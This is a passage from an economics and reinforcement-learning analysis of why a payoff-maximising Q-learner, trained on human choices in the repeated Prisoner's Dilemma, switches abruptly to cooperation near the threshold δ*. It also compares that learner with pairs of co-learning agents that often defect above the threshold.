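The opening must be one of the cooperative states at δ = 0.85. The text of the appendix, which plots all 17 probabilities, does not name the others, but the averages from the later experiment with live participants narrow them down. At δ = 0.85 people earned 87.37 points a round against the optimiser, the optimiser earned 56.12, and people cooperated in 53.7% of rounds. The two players' payoffs differ only when one of them cooperates alone, and then by 120 points. The gap of 31.25 points means that the optimiser cooperated alone more often than people did, by 26% of all rounds.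 It must therefore have cooperated in about 80% of rounds. Solving for all four outcomes gives:

| Outcome at δ = 0.85 | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 51% |
| Only the optimiser cooperated | 29% |
| Only the human cooperated | 3% |
| Both defected | 17% |

Opening rounds make up only about 15% of all rounds at this δ, so the optimiser must also cooperate in states that are common later. These almost certainly include the state after unbroken mutual cooperation.

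The shares also indicate that the optimiser sometimes kept cooperating after its partner defected. The four standard strategies all defect after a round in which they cooperated and their partner didn't. If the optimiser had done the same, it would have defected after about 85% of such rounds. Those defections alone would have made up 25% of all rounds, but the optimiser defected in only 20%. If the published figures are averages over rounds, the learned policy is therefore none of these four.

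Such leniency can raise the learner's payoff against people. Breitmoser's subjects were more likely to cooperate after a round in which only one player defected than after mutual defection. A learner that answers defection with defection makes mutual defection more likely, and people rarely cooperate after it.

By the same calculation, the optimiser cooperated in about 1% of rounds at δ = 0.4 and in none at δ = 0.55. The cooperation at δ = 0.4 can't come from opening rounds, so it must come from later states where the probability of cooperating is above zero.

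Blonski and colleagues interpret the intermediate probabilities as a sign that the choice in those states hardly affects the payoff. The training schedule suggests how these probabilities arise. Because γ keeps rising, any lasting gap between a state's two Q-values eventually pushes the probability to zero or one. The probability can stay in between only if the two Q-values are almost equal, which happens most easily when the learner has never visited the state. Both values then remain at their common starting point and the probability at one half.

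Many states are hard to reach. In the second round, the previous round is also the first, so only four of the 16 later states can occur. The other 12 require a third round, and at δ = 0.4 the first 100 supergames contain only about 27 rounds beyond the second. Once the learner's opening move is fixed, half of the 16 states no longer occur, because they begin with the other move. An intermediate probability in such a state is left over from early training and is not evidence that training favoured a mixed strategy.

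### What happens in play

How much cooperation a policy produces also depends on its partner. At every δ, the optimiser earned more in simulations against the imitator than imitators earned against each other. At δ = 0.4 and 0.55, it gained mainly by defecting, which left its partner with little. At δ = 0.85, it gained mainly by cooperating more, and the imitator scored higher than the optimiser. This is consistent with the optimiser's goal, since its reward has no term for outscoring its partner.

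Blonski and colleagues also let trained optimisers play each other, with no further learning, and report that δ* predicted their cooperation with nearly 100% accuracy. Most of this result follows from the opening moves already described, because two copies of a policy that always opens with the same move will always open with mutual defection or always with mutual cooperation, depending on the move. The simulations therefore add little independent support for δ*.

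At δ = 0.85, two optimisers need to cooperate in only two states, the opening and the one after unbroken mutual cooperation, to cooperate for the whole supergame. They then never reach the states where the policy prescribes defection. Against people, who defected in 46% of rounds, the same policy led to mutual cooperation only about half the time.

The simulations also do not establish that two optimisers are in equilibrium, because each policy is a best response to recorded human play and neither optimiser could adjust to the other. At δ = 0.85, a player that kept learning might discover that its partner tolerates some defections and begin to exploit this. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) instead trained two Q-learners against each other from the start, and neither learned from human play.

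## Why the learned opening move is all or nothing

The optimiser never opened with cooperation at the two lower values of δ and always did at the highest, although the people it trained against varied at all three. Blonski and colleagues call this a corner solution. It is unsurprising because a learner that maximises its expected payoff gains nothing by randomising its opening move against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, even if that opponent's moves are erratic.

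### What a corner solution is

Let p be the probability that a player opens with cooperation. A corner solution is a best choice of p that is either 0 or 1. The term describes one probability, in one state, at one value of δ, so a player with p = 1 can still defect later, as the optimiser does at δ = 0.85.

A population's cooperation rate need not equal any individual's p. If 40% of opening moves are cooperative, four people in ten may always open with cooperation and the rest never, which puts everyone at a corner. Alternatively, each person may play a *mixed strategy*, randomising so that they open with cooperation 40% of the time. Ten supergames per person are enough to tell these extremes apart, because everyone in the divided population would make the same opening move all ten times, while only about 0.6% of people who randomise would do so by chance. Blonski and colleagues' participants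 seem to lie between the extremes, since the imitator's probability of cooperating varies considerably with the person it copies.

A player can also cooperate half the time without randomising. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 at δ = 0.6, the best response to tit-for-tat is to defect when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperate when the partner is about to defect. This earns 7.81 in total, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation and 6.5 for steady defection. The player cooperates every second round, but its probability of cooperating is 0 or 1 in every state.

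### A frozen opponent makes a one-player problem

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a single decision-maker in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the rules that determine them stay fixed over time.

An opponent with a fixed strategy fits this description. Its strategy gives the probability of each possible next move after any history, and this determines the learner's expected reward and the probability of each new history. The opponent is therefore part of the learner's environment.

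Against tit-for-tat, the learner only needs to know whether its partner is about to cooperate or defect. With the running payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0, cooperating with a partner about to cooperate is best once δ reaches 0.375. Cooperating with a partner about to defect gives up 40 points now to restore mutual cooperation, which is worthwhile once δ reaches 4/9, or about 0.444. The learner should therefore always defect below 0.375, repeat its own last move between the two values, and always cooperate above 0.444. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* derives the same three plans. At each threshold, the best move switches directly from defection to cooperation, without passing through intermediate probabilities.

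The same holds for any Markov decision process. If a policy randomises in some state, the value of that state is a weighted average of the values of its two actions, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Always taking the better action therefore doesn't lower the value of that state or of any state that leads to it. Repeating this step for each state produces a policy that never randomises and earns at least as much as the original.

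In *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) prove geometrically that no randomisation is needed to maximise average reward. They describe a policy by how often each combination of state and action occurs. The average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner corresponds to a policy without randomisation.

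The best response can be deterministic even when the opponent randomises. In *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, Wang and Lin (2019) consider an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.1 after two consecutive defections by the other player and with probability 0.9 otherwise. The best response is to alternate between cooperation and defection. Unpredictability helps against someone who could learn a player's habits and exploit them, but an opponent with a fixed strategy reacts only to the moves themselves.

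This theorem does not apply to the optimiser, because it assumes the learner sees the full state, and the optimiser can't see which person the imitator is copying.

### The opening as a straight line

A simpler argument covers the opening even when the learner can't identify its partner. The opening state occurs exactly once per supergame. Let V(C) be the expected total from opening with cooperation and then following the learner's later rules, and let V(D) be the same for defection. Then

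expected total = p × V(C) + (1 − p) × V(D) = V(D) + p × [V(C) − V(D)].

The partner sees the opening move but not the probability p behind it, so V(C) and V(D) do not depend on p. The expected total is therefore a straight line in p. If the line rises, the best choice is p = 1, and if it falls, p = 0. This is true whatever the learner does in its other 16 states. It is also true when the learner is uncertain about its partner, because V(C) and V(D) are averages over all the partners it might meet.

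For example, let four partners in ten play grim trigger and six always defect. The learner plays grim trigger if it opens with cooperation and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.55, opening with cooperation earns 200 points against grim trigger and 49 against a defector, an average of 109.3. Opening with defection earns 169 and 89, an average of 120.9. The expected totals for three values of p are:

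| Probability of opening with cooperation | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120.9 | 298.7 |
| 0.4 | 116.3 | 329.6 |
| 1 | 109.3 | 376.0 |

Matching the population's 40% is never the best choice here. The totals would be the same if every partner tossed a weighted coin before each supergame to choose between grim trigger and always defect, so the argument applies to both kinds of population.

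### Ties

At δ = 9/14, or about 0.643, both openings in this example earn 144 points, so the line is flat and every value of p is optimal. A mixed opening can be optimal at such a tie, but it never earns more than p = 0 or p = 1.

Against some opponents, every strategy with a one-round memory earns the learner the same long-run average, so it gains nothing by switching between them. In one of Wang and Lin's examples, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that average is 2 points a round. The opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.1 after mutual defection, 0.7 if only the learner defected and 0.2 if only the learner cooperated. Changing just one of these probabilities can break the tie. If the 0.7 falls to 0.5, always cooperating is the best response and still earns 2 points, while always defecting earns 1.67. If it rises to 0.8, always defecting earns 2.33 and always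 cooperating still earns 2.

Ties also arise in states that the learner never reaches. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, point out that a player who cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation, and always defects after any other outcome, does equally well in the long run. Once that player has defected, mutual cooperation never occurs again, so its rule for that state doesn't affect its long-run payoff.

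### Noise in the choice rule

A learner whose choices stay partly random doesn't reach a corner. The optimiser could reach one because the γ in its logit rule rose throughout training. If γ had stayed at 0.1, a learner with correct values in the example above would have behaved like this:

| δ | V(C) − V(D) | Exact maximiser opens with cooperation | Logit learner, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −22.7 | never | 9% |
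| 0.55 | −11.6 | never | 24% |
| 0.6 | −6.0 | never | 35% |
| 0.7 | +10.7 | always | 74% |
| 0.85 | +77.3 | always | over 99.9% |

The last column looks much more like a human population, although the learner has the same estimates as the exact maximiser. At γ = 9, which the optimiser reached after 1,000 supergames, there is practically no chance of cooperation even at δ = 0.6, where the difference is only six points.

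The switch stays abrupt under another kind of noise, ε-greedy exploration. A learner with ε = 0.1 picks its opening move at random 10% of the time, so it chooses the worse opening 5% of the time, whatever the difference in payoff. Its cooperation rate therefore jumps from 5% to 95% at the threshold. For the rate to change gradually, errors must become rarer as they lose the learner more payoff.

### Memory that lumps situations together

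Randomising can be better than any fixed choice when different situations look the same to the learner. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that the learner can't tell apart. Action A earns a reward in the first state and moves the learner to the second. In the second state, A incurs an equal penalty and the learner stays there. Action B does the same with the states swapped.

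Suppose the reward is 10 points and the discount factor is 0.9. A learner that could see the state would earn a discounted total of 100. Without that information, always choosing A earns at best 10 once and then −10 for ever, a total of −80, and always choosing B is no better. Tossing a fair coin each time earns 0 on average, which is far better than a fixed choice but well below the 80 or more that the learner could earn by remembering its last action and alternating between A and B.

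The straight-line argument fails because the same decision recurs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes the simplest version of the "absentminded driver" problem, in which a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always exiting means leaving too early and never exiting means missing both, so either way the payoff is 0. A driver who exits with probability q succeeds with probability (1 − q) × q, a curve that peaks at 1/4 when q = 1/2. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, where payoffs are polynomials in the choice probabilities and the degree rises when a decision recurs and the player can't distinguish it from its earlier occurrences.

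The optimiser makes its opening move only once per supergame, so its payoff is linear in p. Other states can recur within a supergame. For example, the state after unbroken mutual cooperation can occur in both the second round and the tenth.

Randomising can help in these later states because the player doesn't know which type of partner it faces. In a tournament that Wang and Lin constructed, a player with a one-round memory faces nine opponents of one type and one of another. It would do best to always cooperate with the common type and always defect against the rare one, but it must use the same rule against everyone. The best deterministic rule is tit-for-tat, which averages 1.90 points a round. A partly random rule averages 2.02. It cooperates 90% of the time after a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected, and 10% of the time after mutual defection.

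Remembering more can reduce the handicap. Glynatsi and Knight optimised a strategy with 17 probabilities, based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' latest moves. Against 152 random pairs of opponents, this strategy always did at least as well as the best strategy with a one-round memory, and often better. The optimiser's record of the first round serves the same purpose.

No general result shows that the optimiser's other 16 probabilities must be zero or one. Montúfar and colleagues prove that, with two actions, some optimal policy randomises in at most as many states as there are ambiguous states. Each of the optimiser's 17 states is ambiguous because it is compatible with many different people, so this bound rules nothing out. But ambiguity doesn't make randomising necessary, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on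 how generally randomising helps.

This also weakens Blonski and colleagues' reading of the intermediate probabilities as a sign that the choice hardly affects the payoff. When the learner in Singh and colleagues' example tosses a fair coin, A and B have equal average values, so choosing either one once makes no difference, but always choosing A would greatly reduce the payoff. So when Q-values are equal in a recurring state, the mixture itself can be valuable.

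Limited memory can also lead the learner to the wrong opening. The straight line guarantees that the best opening lies at a corner, but the learner still has to find the right one. It estimates V(C) from the Q-values stored for the next state, and Singh and colleagues show that such estimates can settle on wrong values when one state covers several different situations. Partners who are still cooperating in the tenth round are probably more cooperative than those who have just opened with cooperation, so a value averaged over both rounds may overstate the value of opening with cooperation. This is one reason the simulations of the finished policy matter.

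### Sharp switches without strategic insight

A learner that maximises its expected total against fixed odds will switch abruptly from defection to cooperation, just as a program choosing between two slot machines would switch machines. If one machine gives 120.9 points on average and the other 109.3, an exact maximiser always plays the first, and it switches completely if the averages change places. To behave this way, the learner need not understand the strategic situation or have any idea of a partner, a promise or a threat.

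The partner's responses determine whether cooperation is ever the better choice. Wang and Lin prove that always defecting is the best response to a partner whose chance of cooperating is the same after every outcome. If the algorithm that learned to cooperate with the imitator were trained against such partners instead, it would learn to open with defection at every δ below 1. Adjusting to an unfamiliar kind of partner without retraining would be better evidence of insight than a sharp switch from defection to cooperation at the threshold.

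Risk aversion could move the switching point but would not make the switch gradual. A risk-averse learner would still average a curved function of its total score over its two openings, so its objective would still be a straight line in p. A bonus for unpredictable play, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, makes the objective curved in p, and the best p then follows the logit rule. An opponent that also learned could respond over time to how often the learner cooperates, and V(C) and V(D) would then depend on p.

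Even if each learner switched sharply from defecting to cooperating, the average cooperation rate across learners trained against different populations would rise gradually, as it does across people with different beliefs.

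## Why the switch falls near δ*

A learner that maximises its payoff against fixed opponents switches abruptly from defection to cooperation, but it need not switch at δ*. Where it switches depends on its opponents. Four premises together explain why the optimiser's openings matched δ*:

1. The learner finds the opening move that earns the most against its training population.
2. That population behaves roughly like a mixture of conditional cooperators, who keep cooperating only with a cooperative partner, and people who always defect.
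3. Opening with cooperation earns more once the share of conditional cooperators exceeds a certain level, and this level falls as δ rises.
4. The recorded people fell short of that level at the two values of δ below δ* and exceeded it at the value above.

The repeated training runs support the first premise. Blonski and colleagues published enough figures to check the other three premises, although they did not calculate where the switch should fall.

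### The share that makes cooperation worthwhile

Suppose that the conditional cooperators all play grim trigger. Since cooperating with an always-defector loses 40 points, cooperation breaks even when the share of grim-trigger partners is

40 / (40 + gain against grim trigger),

which is the earlier belief formula in points. The next table compares this share with how often the recorded people opened with cooperation, treating everyone who did so as a grim-trigger player:

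| δ | Gain against grim trigger | Share needed | Share observed | Average advantage of opening with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 points | 92% | 41% | −22 points |
| 0.55 | 31 points | 56% | 53% | −2 points |
| 0.583 (δ*) | 40 points | 50% | – | – |
| 0.85 | 253 points | 14% | 77% | +185 points |

The learner should therefore defect at δ = 0.4, narrowly defect at 0.55 and cooperate at 0.85, as the optimiser did.

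Between the lowest and highest δ, the needed share falls by 79 percentage points, while the observed share rises by only 35. If people had opened with cooperation at the same rate at all three values of δ, the learner would have chosen the same three openings for any rate between 14% and 56%. The learner could therefore match δ* even if the participants did not follow it themselves.

The result at δ = 0.55 is very close to the break-even point. The 53% leaves out everyone's first three supergames, when people cooperated more, but the description of the imitator doesn't mention leaving them out. Across all three values of δ, the rate of cooperative openings fell by 1.8 percentage points per supergame. Adding the first three supergames back at that rate gives about 56%, the break-even point. If every conditional cooperator played grim trigger, the learner would have had almost no reason to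 prefer defection at δ = 0.55.

### Partners who forgive

Most people who open with cooperation do not play grim trigger. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed about 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. When they matched each person to the closest deterministic strategy, they classified 22% as grim-trigger players and 21% as tit-for-tat players. When they also allowed semi-grim strategies, these shares fell to 5% and 8%, and a semi-grim strategy was the best fit for 61% of people.

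A player who opens with defection isn't necessarily an always-defector either. Backhaus and Breitmoser distinguish defectors from two kinds of cooperators, strong and cautious. Both kinds play semi-grim strategies after the first round, but cautious cooperators are less likely to open with cooperation. So some people who open with defection will respond to a partner who cooperates.

A learner loses less by opening with defection when its opponent is forgiving. Against tit-for-tat, it can defect once, accept a payoff of zero in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.85, cooperating from the start earns only 0.85 × 90 − 30 = 46.5 points more than this sequence. Against grim trigger, cooperating earns 253 points more than defecting. Win-stay lose-shift is even more forgiving than tit-for-tat. It cooperates again after one round of mutual defection, so cooperating from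 the start gains only 0.85 × 50 − 30 = 12.5 points. The optimiser's 17 states allow either sequence.

The share of cooperative openings needed to make cooperation worthwhile therefore depends on how the partners play later:

| How partners play | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger or always defect | 92% | 56% | 14% |
| Tit-for-tat or always defect | 92% | 67% | 46% |
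| Win-stay lose-shift or always defect | No share is enough | No share is enough | 76% |
| Average human rates after the opening | No share is enough | 79% | Any share is enough |
| Observed share of cooperative openings | 41% | 53% | 77% |

The row for average human rates uses data from Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in which people cooperated 96.6% of the time after mutual cooperation, 30.6% after cooperating alone, 33.2% after defecting alone and 5.2% after mutual defection. The calculation gives every partner these rates after the first round and assumes the learner responds optimally. At δ = 0.55, opening with cooperation then earns about 8 points less than opening with defection, compared with 2 points less in the grim-trigger calculation. Human leniency may therefore explain why the optimiser defected so reliably at this δ.

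The same row probably makes cooperation look too attractive at δ = 0.85, because it gives anyone who has just defected alone a 33% chance of cooperating next, and a habitual defector's chance would be lower. All four partner models still give defect, defect and cooperate as the three openings, although with win-stay lose-shift the observed share at δ = 0.85 is less than a percentage point above the level needed. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on grim trigger, but the three results aren't enough to identify which kind of partner the learner was responding to.

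With tit-for-tat partners, δ* can also differ from the point at which cooperating first becomes the best response. δ* compares only two complete strategies, but a learner can also defect first and return to cooperation later. If half its partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, cooperating first is the best choice only from δ = 7/9, or about 0.78. With grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat, the learner would switch exactly at δ*, which is 0.583.

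### The same calculation for other payoffs

Dal Bó and Fréchette's six games of 2011 give a rough check on whether the match was peculiar to one set of payoffs. If a learner had trained against their subjects, and if those who opened with cooperation all played grim trigger and the rest always defected, the comparison would have been:

| R | δ | δ* | Share needed | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
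| 32 | 0.5 | 0.82 | No share is enough | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

The observed share is below the needed share in all three games where δ is below δ*, and above it in all three where δ is above δ*. The difference is clear in five of the six games. This pattern suggests that Blonski and colleagues did not just happen to choose favourable payoffs.

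The decision is close when R = 48 and δ = 0.5, where the learner would cooperate by a margin of one percentage point. If the conditional cooperators played tit-for-tat instead, the share needed for cooperation would be 45%, and the learner would open with defection even though δ is above δ*. This game would be a good one for training an actual learner.

### Different opponents, same δ*

δ* depends only on the payoffs, so it stays at 0.583 whoever the opponents are. A learner's best opening does not. If 60% of partners play grim trigger and the rest always defect, cooperation becomes worthwhile at δ = 0.53. At δ = 0.55 the learner would earn about 139.6 points by opening with cooperation and 136.9 by opening with defection, so it would cooperate below δ*. If only 40% play grim trigger, as in the example used earlier for the straight-line argument, it would keep defecting until δ = 0.643.

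If every partner either always cooperated or always defected, the learner would defect at every δ below 1, whatever the mixture. For example, suppose that 77% of partners at δ = 0.85 always cooperated and the rest always defected. They would open with cooperation as often as the recorded people did, but the learner would never cooperate.

A learner whose partners are all conditional cooperators may still defect when δ is above δ*. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ* is 0.6. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation from δ = 1/2, but tit-for-tat only from 2/3, because it punishes a single defection for only one round. At δ = 0.65, a learner that met only tit-for-tat players would therefore open with defection and then alternate between cooperation and defection.

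These results come from calculations, not training. A real learner could fail to find a best response when the two openings differ by only two or three points, but the larger differences should be easy to reproduce with the published training procedure.

### What three values of δ can show

The training results show only that the switch falls between 0.55 and 0.85. Blonski and colleagues preregistered two values of δ above δ* but ran only one. They point out that the three values they ran still cover much of the range where δ* can be used to make predictions. But adding 0.65, for instance, would have cut the gap to a third of its width.

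The population calculation also allows a wide range of switching points. Suppose the rate at which people open by cooperating rises linearly from 53% at δ = 0.55 to 77% at δ = 0.85. The learner would then switch at about 0.56 if the conditional cooperators played grim trigger, about 0.63 if they played tit-for-tat and just below 0.85 if they played win-stay lose-shift. If partners instead followed the average human rates, it would switch at about 0.61. All four values fit the published results as well as 0.583 does.

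Other theoretical thresholds also fall in the gap. With the payoffs used here, two win-stay lose-shift players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 0.6. A player who defects gains 30 points immediately, but both players defect in the next round, and the player then earns 50 points less than under mutual cooperation. Defecting stops being profitable when δ × 50 reaches 30.

This threshold matters more for learners that train against each other. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies pairs of learners with a one-round memory in the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the partner's. When exploration is rare, the only deterministic strategies stable against themselves are always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, each with its own threshold. The win-stay lose-shift threshold is less likely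 to explain the switch in a learner trained against recorded human play, because Backhaus and Breitmoser found that this strategy best described fewer than 1% of subjects.

Changing the payoffs would separate the two thresholds much better than testing more values of δ, because human behaviour would hardly differ between δ = 0.583 and δ = 0.6. Kasberger and colleagues combine R = 32, 40 and 48 with δ = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, keeping T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. With R = 32, δ* is 0.82, but win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any δ, because a player who defects gains 18 points and loses only 7 in the round of mutual defection that follows. If a learner trained on records of people playing this game opened with cooperation at δ = 0.9, that would count against the win-stay lose-shift threshold. With R = 48, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium from δ = 0.09 and δ* is 0.39, so opening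 with cooperation at δ = 0.25 would count against δ* instead.

Kasberger and colleagues use their grid to compare pairs of learners with pairs of people. Training a payoff-maximiser on the human choices from each of the 12 games would show whether its switching point moves with δ* as the payoffs change.

### Two readings of the match

Blonski and colleagues interpret the result to mean that profit-maximising algorithms "figure out the same cooperation criterion as abstract game theory does", but by processing data from human populations.

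Such agreement may hold more generally, because people's opening moves respond to the same payoffs that determine δ*. Backhaus and Breitmoser calculated how much a player would earn by cooperating in each situation if the partner followed the average behaviour in that experiment. Among experienced subjects, this incentive explained about 80% of the differences in opening moves between treatments, by a standard measure of fit, but less than 20% of the differences in moves after any later history. They also found that the share of defectors falls as δ approaches δ*. A learner trained on human choices is therefore likely to meet more cooperative partners in games where cooperation is less risky.

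The alternative reading is that the learner found what earned it a higher payoff against its particular opponents, and that the result agreed with δ* because of which opponents it faced. Each training run used a single δ, so none of the three learners could have discovered a rule relating cooperation to δ. The sucker's payoff S affects both the learner's choice and δ*, but the learner weights it by how often partners actually defect, while δ* gives it a weight of one half. At δ = 0.55, the tested value closest to δ*, 53% of the recorded openings were cooperative, so the two weights were almost the same.

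In other human populations, the share of players who open with cooperation at δ* may not be so close to half. Breitmoser fitted a curve to 18 laboratory treatments and found that, at δ*, about half of all pairs included at least one player who opened with cooperation. If the two players in a pair choose independently, only about 30% of individuals opened with cooperation. A learner trained on those subjects would probably open with cooperation only at a δ somewhat above δ*.

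The second reading explains the evidence better because it accounts for all three openings using only the payoffs and the opponents' behaviour. It also identifies populations for which the switch should not fall near δ*. δ* is still a reasonable forecast for someone who knows the payoffs but nothing about the opponents.

Blonski and colleagues could test between the two readings with their existing recordings. At δ = 0.55, they could remove enough of the people who usually opened with defection to raise the share of cooperative openings above 80%, then retrain the learner. This would not change the payoffs or δ*, so a learner that follows δ* should still open with defection, while one that responds to its opponents should switch to cooperation.

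## When both players are learning

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues trained their optimiser against recorded human choices, so its opponents' behaviour did not change between the first and last supergames. In *co-learning*, both players keep updating, so each faces an opponent that changes during training. Pairs of learners trained this way often defect when δ is well above δ*.

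### Each learner's target moves

If learner A currently plays tit-for-tat in the running example, with payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0 and δ = 0.85, learner B's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns both of them 90 points a round. But A's best response to a partner who always cooperates is to always defect, which earns A 120. B then does best by defecting too, so both end up with 40 even though each change was the best response to the partner's strategy at the time.

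For this reason, tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Yuxin Geng and colleagues' study of pairs of learners. Only three strategies can be stable against themselves: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Only a pair that shares one of these strategies has no reason to keep changing.

Actual learners adjust their Q-values gradually rather than jumping from one best response to the next. These values average over many past rounds, so they partly reflect how a partner behaved before it changed. The strategies that learners settle on can therefore depend on their exploration rates, learning rates, initial Q-values and partners, none of which appear in the formula for δ*.

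### Defection above δ*

Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners on the twelve games introduced earlier, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. In each of 1,000 runs per game, two new learners with a one-round memory played each other in one continuous game. They explored almost all the time at first and hardly at all by the end, on a schedule that gave each Q-value about 20 updates from purely random play. Training stopped when neither learner had changed its preferred action in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The learners then played another 1,000 rounds without updating.

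For comparison, the researchers recruited 240 people to play the four games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, which earlier experiments had not covered. They took the human results for the other eight games from published experiments. The table shows how often each group cooperated, counting all rounds:

| δ | R = 32 (δ* = 0.82) | R = 40 (δ* = 0.61) | R = 48 (δ* = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
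| 0.5 | learners 0%, people 8% | learners 0%, people 21% | learners 3%, people 45% |
| 0.75 | learners 0%, people 19% | learners 0.35%, people 60% | learners 31%, people 68% |
| 0.9 | learners 9%, people 36% | learners 39%, people 80% | learners 66%, people 89% |
| 0.95 | learners 38%, people 52% | learners 55%, people 83% | learners 60%, people 88% |

The learners never cooperated in the three games below δ*. They cooperated in more than half of all rounds in only three of the nine games above it. Cooperation generally rose with R and δ, as it did among people, but it started later and reached lower levels.

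The game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that self-interested learners cooperate once δ exceeds δ*. Its δ is well above the threshold of 0.61, and people cooperated in about 60% of rounds, but learners playing each other almost always defected. By the earlier calculation, a learner trained on human choices from the same game should strongly prefer to open with cooperation. The payoffs and δ are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the opponent.

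Some of the averages combine very different runs. With R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points, close to the largest possible for an average of 39%. Most pairs must therefore have ended up cooperating either almost always or almost never.

### Strategies that people hardly use

With R = 48, the learners' most common strategy at high δ was what Kasberger and colleagues call *win-shift lose-shift*, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half of all rounds. The share of learners using this strategy rose from 56% at δ = 0.9 to 64% at δ = 0.95, which explains why cooperation fell slightly between those values.

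Win-shift lose-shift is never an equilibrium, because a player can gain by defecting in the rounds when its partner cooperates, and the cycle carries on as before. With R = 48, this earns 50 points instead of 48, a gain of only two points every two rounds. With R = 40, the gain is ten points, and only 7% to 9% of learners used the strategy. Learners seem to keep using it when deviating would gain them little.

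The researchers suggest how the strategy can arise from two learners that defect in every state. Each learner keeps updating its Q-value for defecting after mutual defection, while its Q-value for cooperating in that state doesn't change. If the value for defecting falls below the value for cooperating, the learner tries cooperating. If only one does so, it gets the sucker's payoff and soon stops, but if both do so at about the same time, each receives R, which reinforces cooperation.

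People used different strategies to cooperate. In the four new games, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and their close variants accounted for 83% to 95% of human strategies. The learners rarely learned grim trigger, and people did not use win-stay lose-shift or win-shift lose-shift. Giving the learners a memory of two or three rounds did not close the gap in cooperation at the standard level of exploration.

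### Exploration, starting values and partners

More exploration did not simply raise or lower cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues ran one version with fifty times as much random exploration and another in which the exploration rate never fell below 5%. Cooperation rates in six of the games were:

| Game | Standard exploration | Fifty times as much | Never below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 38% | 8% | 0.4% |
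| R = 40, δ = 0.9 | 39% | 20% | 3% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 31% | 27% | 16% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.9 | 66% | 81% | 84% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 60% | 91% | 92% |

All six games lie above δ*. Exploration nearly eliminated cooperation in some of them and made it almost universal in others. In the most cooperative games, win-stay lose-shift replaced win-shift lose-shift as the most common strategy. With R = 32, win-stay lose-shift can't hold a pair together, because it isn't an equilibrium at any δ. (The researchers describe it as one at δ = 0.95, but a single round of mutual defection costs a defector too little.)

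With R = 40 and δ = 0.9, lowering the learning rate α from 0.15 to 0.05 reduced cooperation from 39% to about 16%. Starting values mattered less. With R = 40 and δ = 0.95, starting every Q-value at the highest total a player could earn raised cooperation from 55% to 71%. With δ = 0.75, cooperation stayed at 0.5% or less for all the starting values tried.

The standard version has no separate supergames, unlike the experiments with people, so the researchers ran two versions with random endings. When the same two learners kept meeting in new supergames, little changed. When ten learners swapped partners after every supergame, as people do in the laboratory, cooperation stayed below 10% except with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

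Making the learners' conditions more like those of the human subjects thus widened the gap between learners and humans. The larger group also needed longer training, which may account for part of the difference. The strategies probably changed because a learner in a group of ten can't synchronise its moves with one partner and regularly meets defectors. Grim trigger loses only one round to a defector, whereas win-stay lose-shift keeps returning to cooperation.

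### Which equilibrium survives constant exploration

Researchers have looked for a different threshold for pairs of learners. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), Dolgopolov proved results for learners without memory, which we discuss below. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Schaefer fitted a boundary to simulations of learners with a one-round memory.

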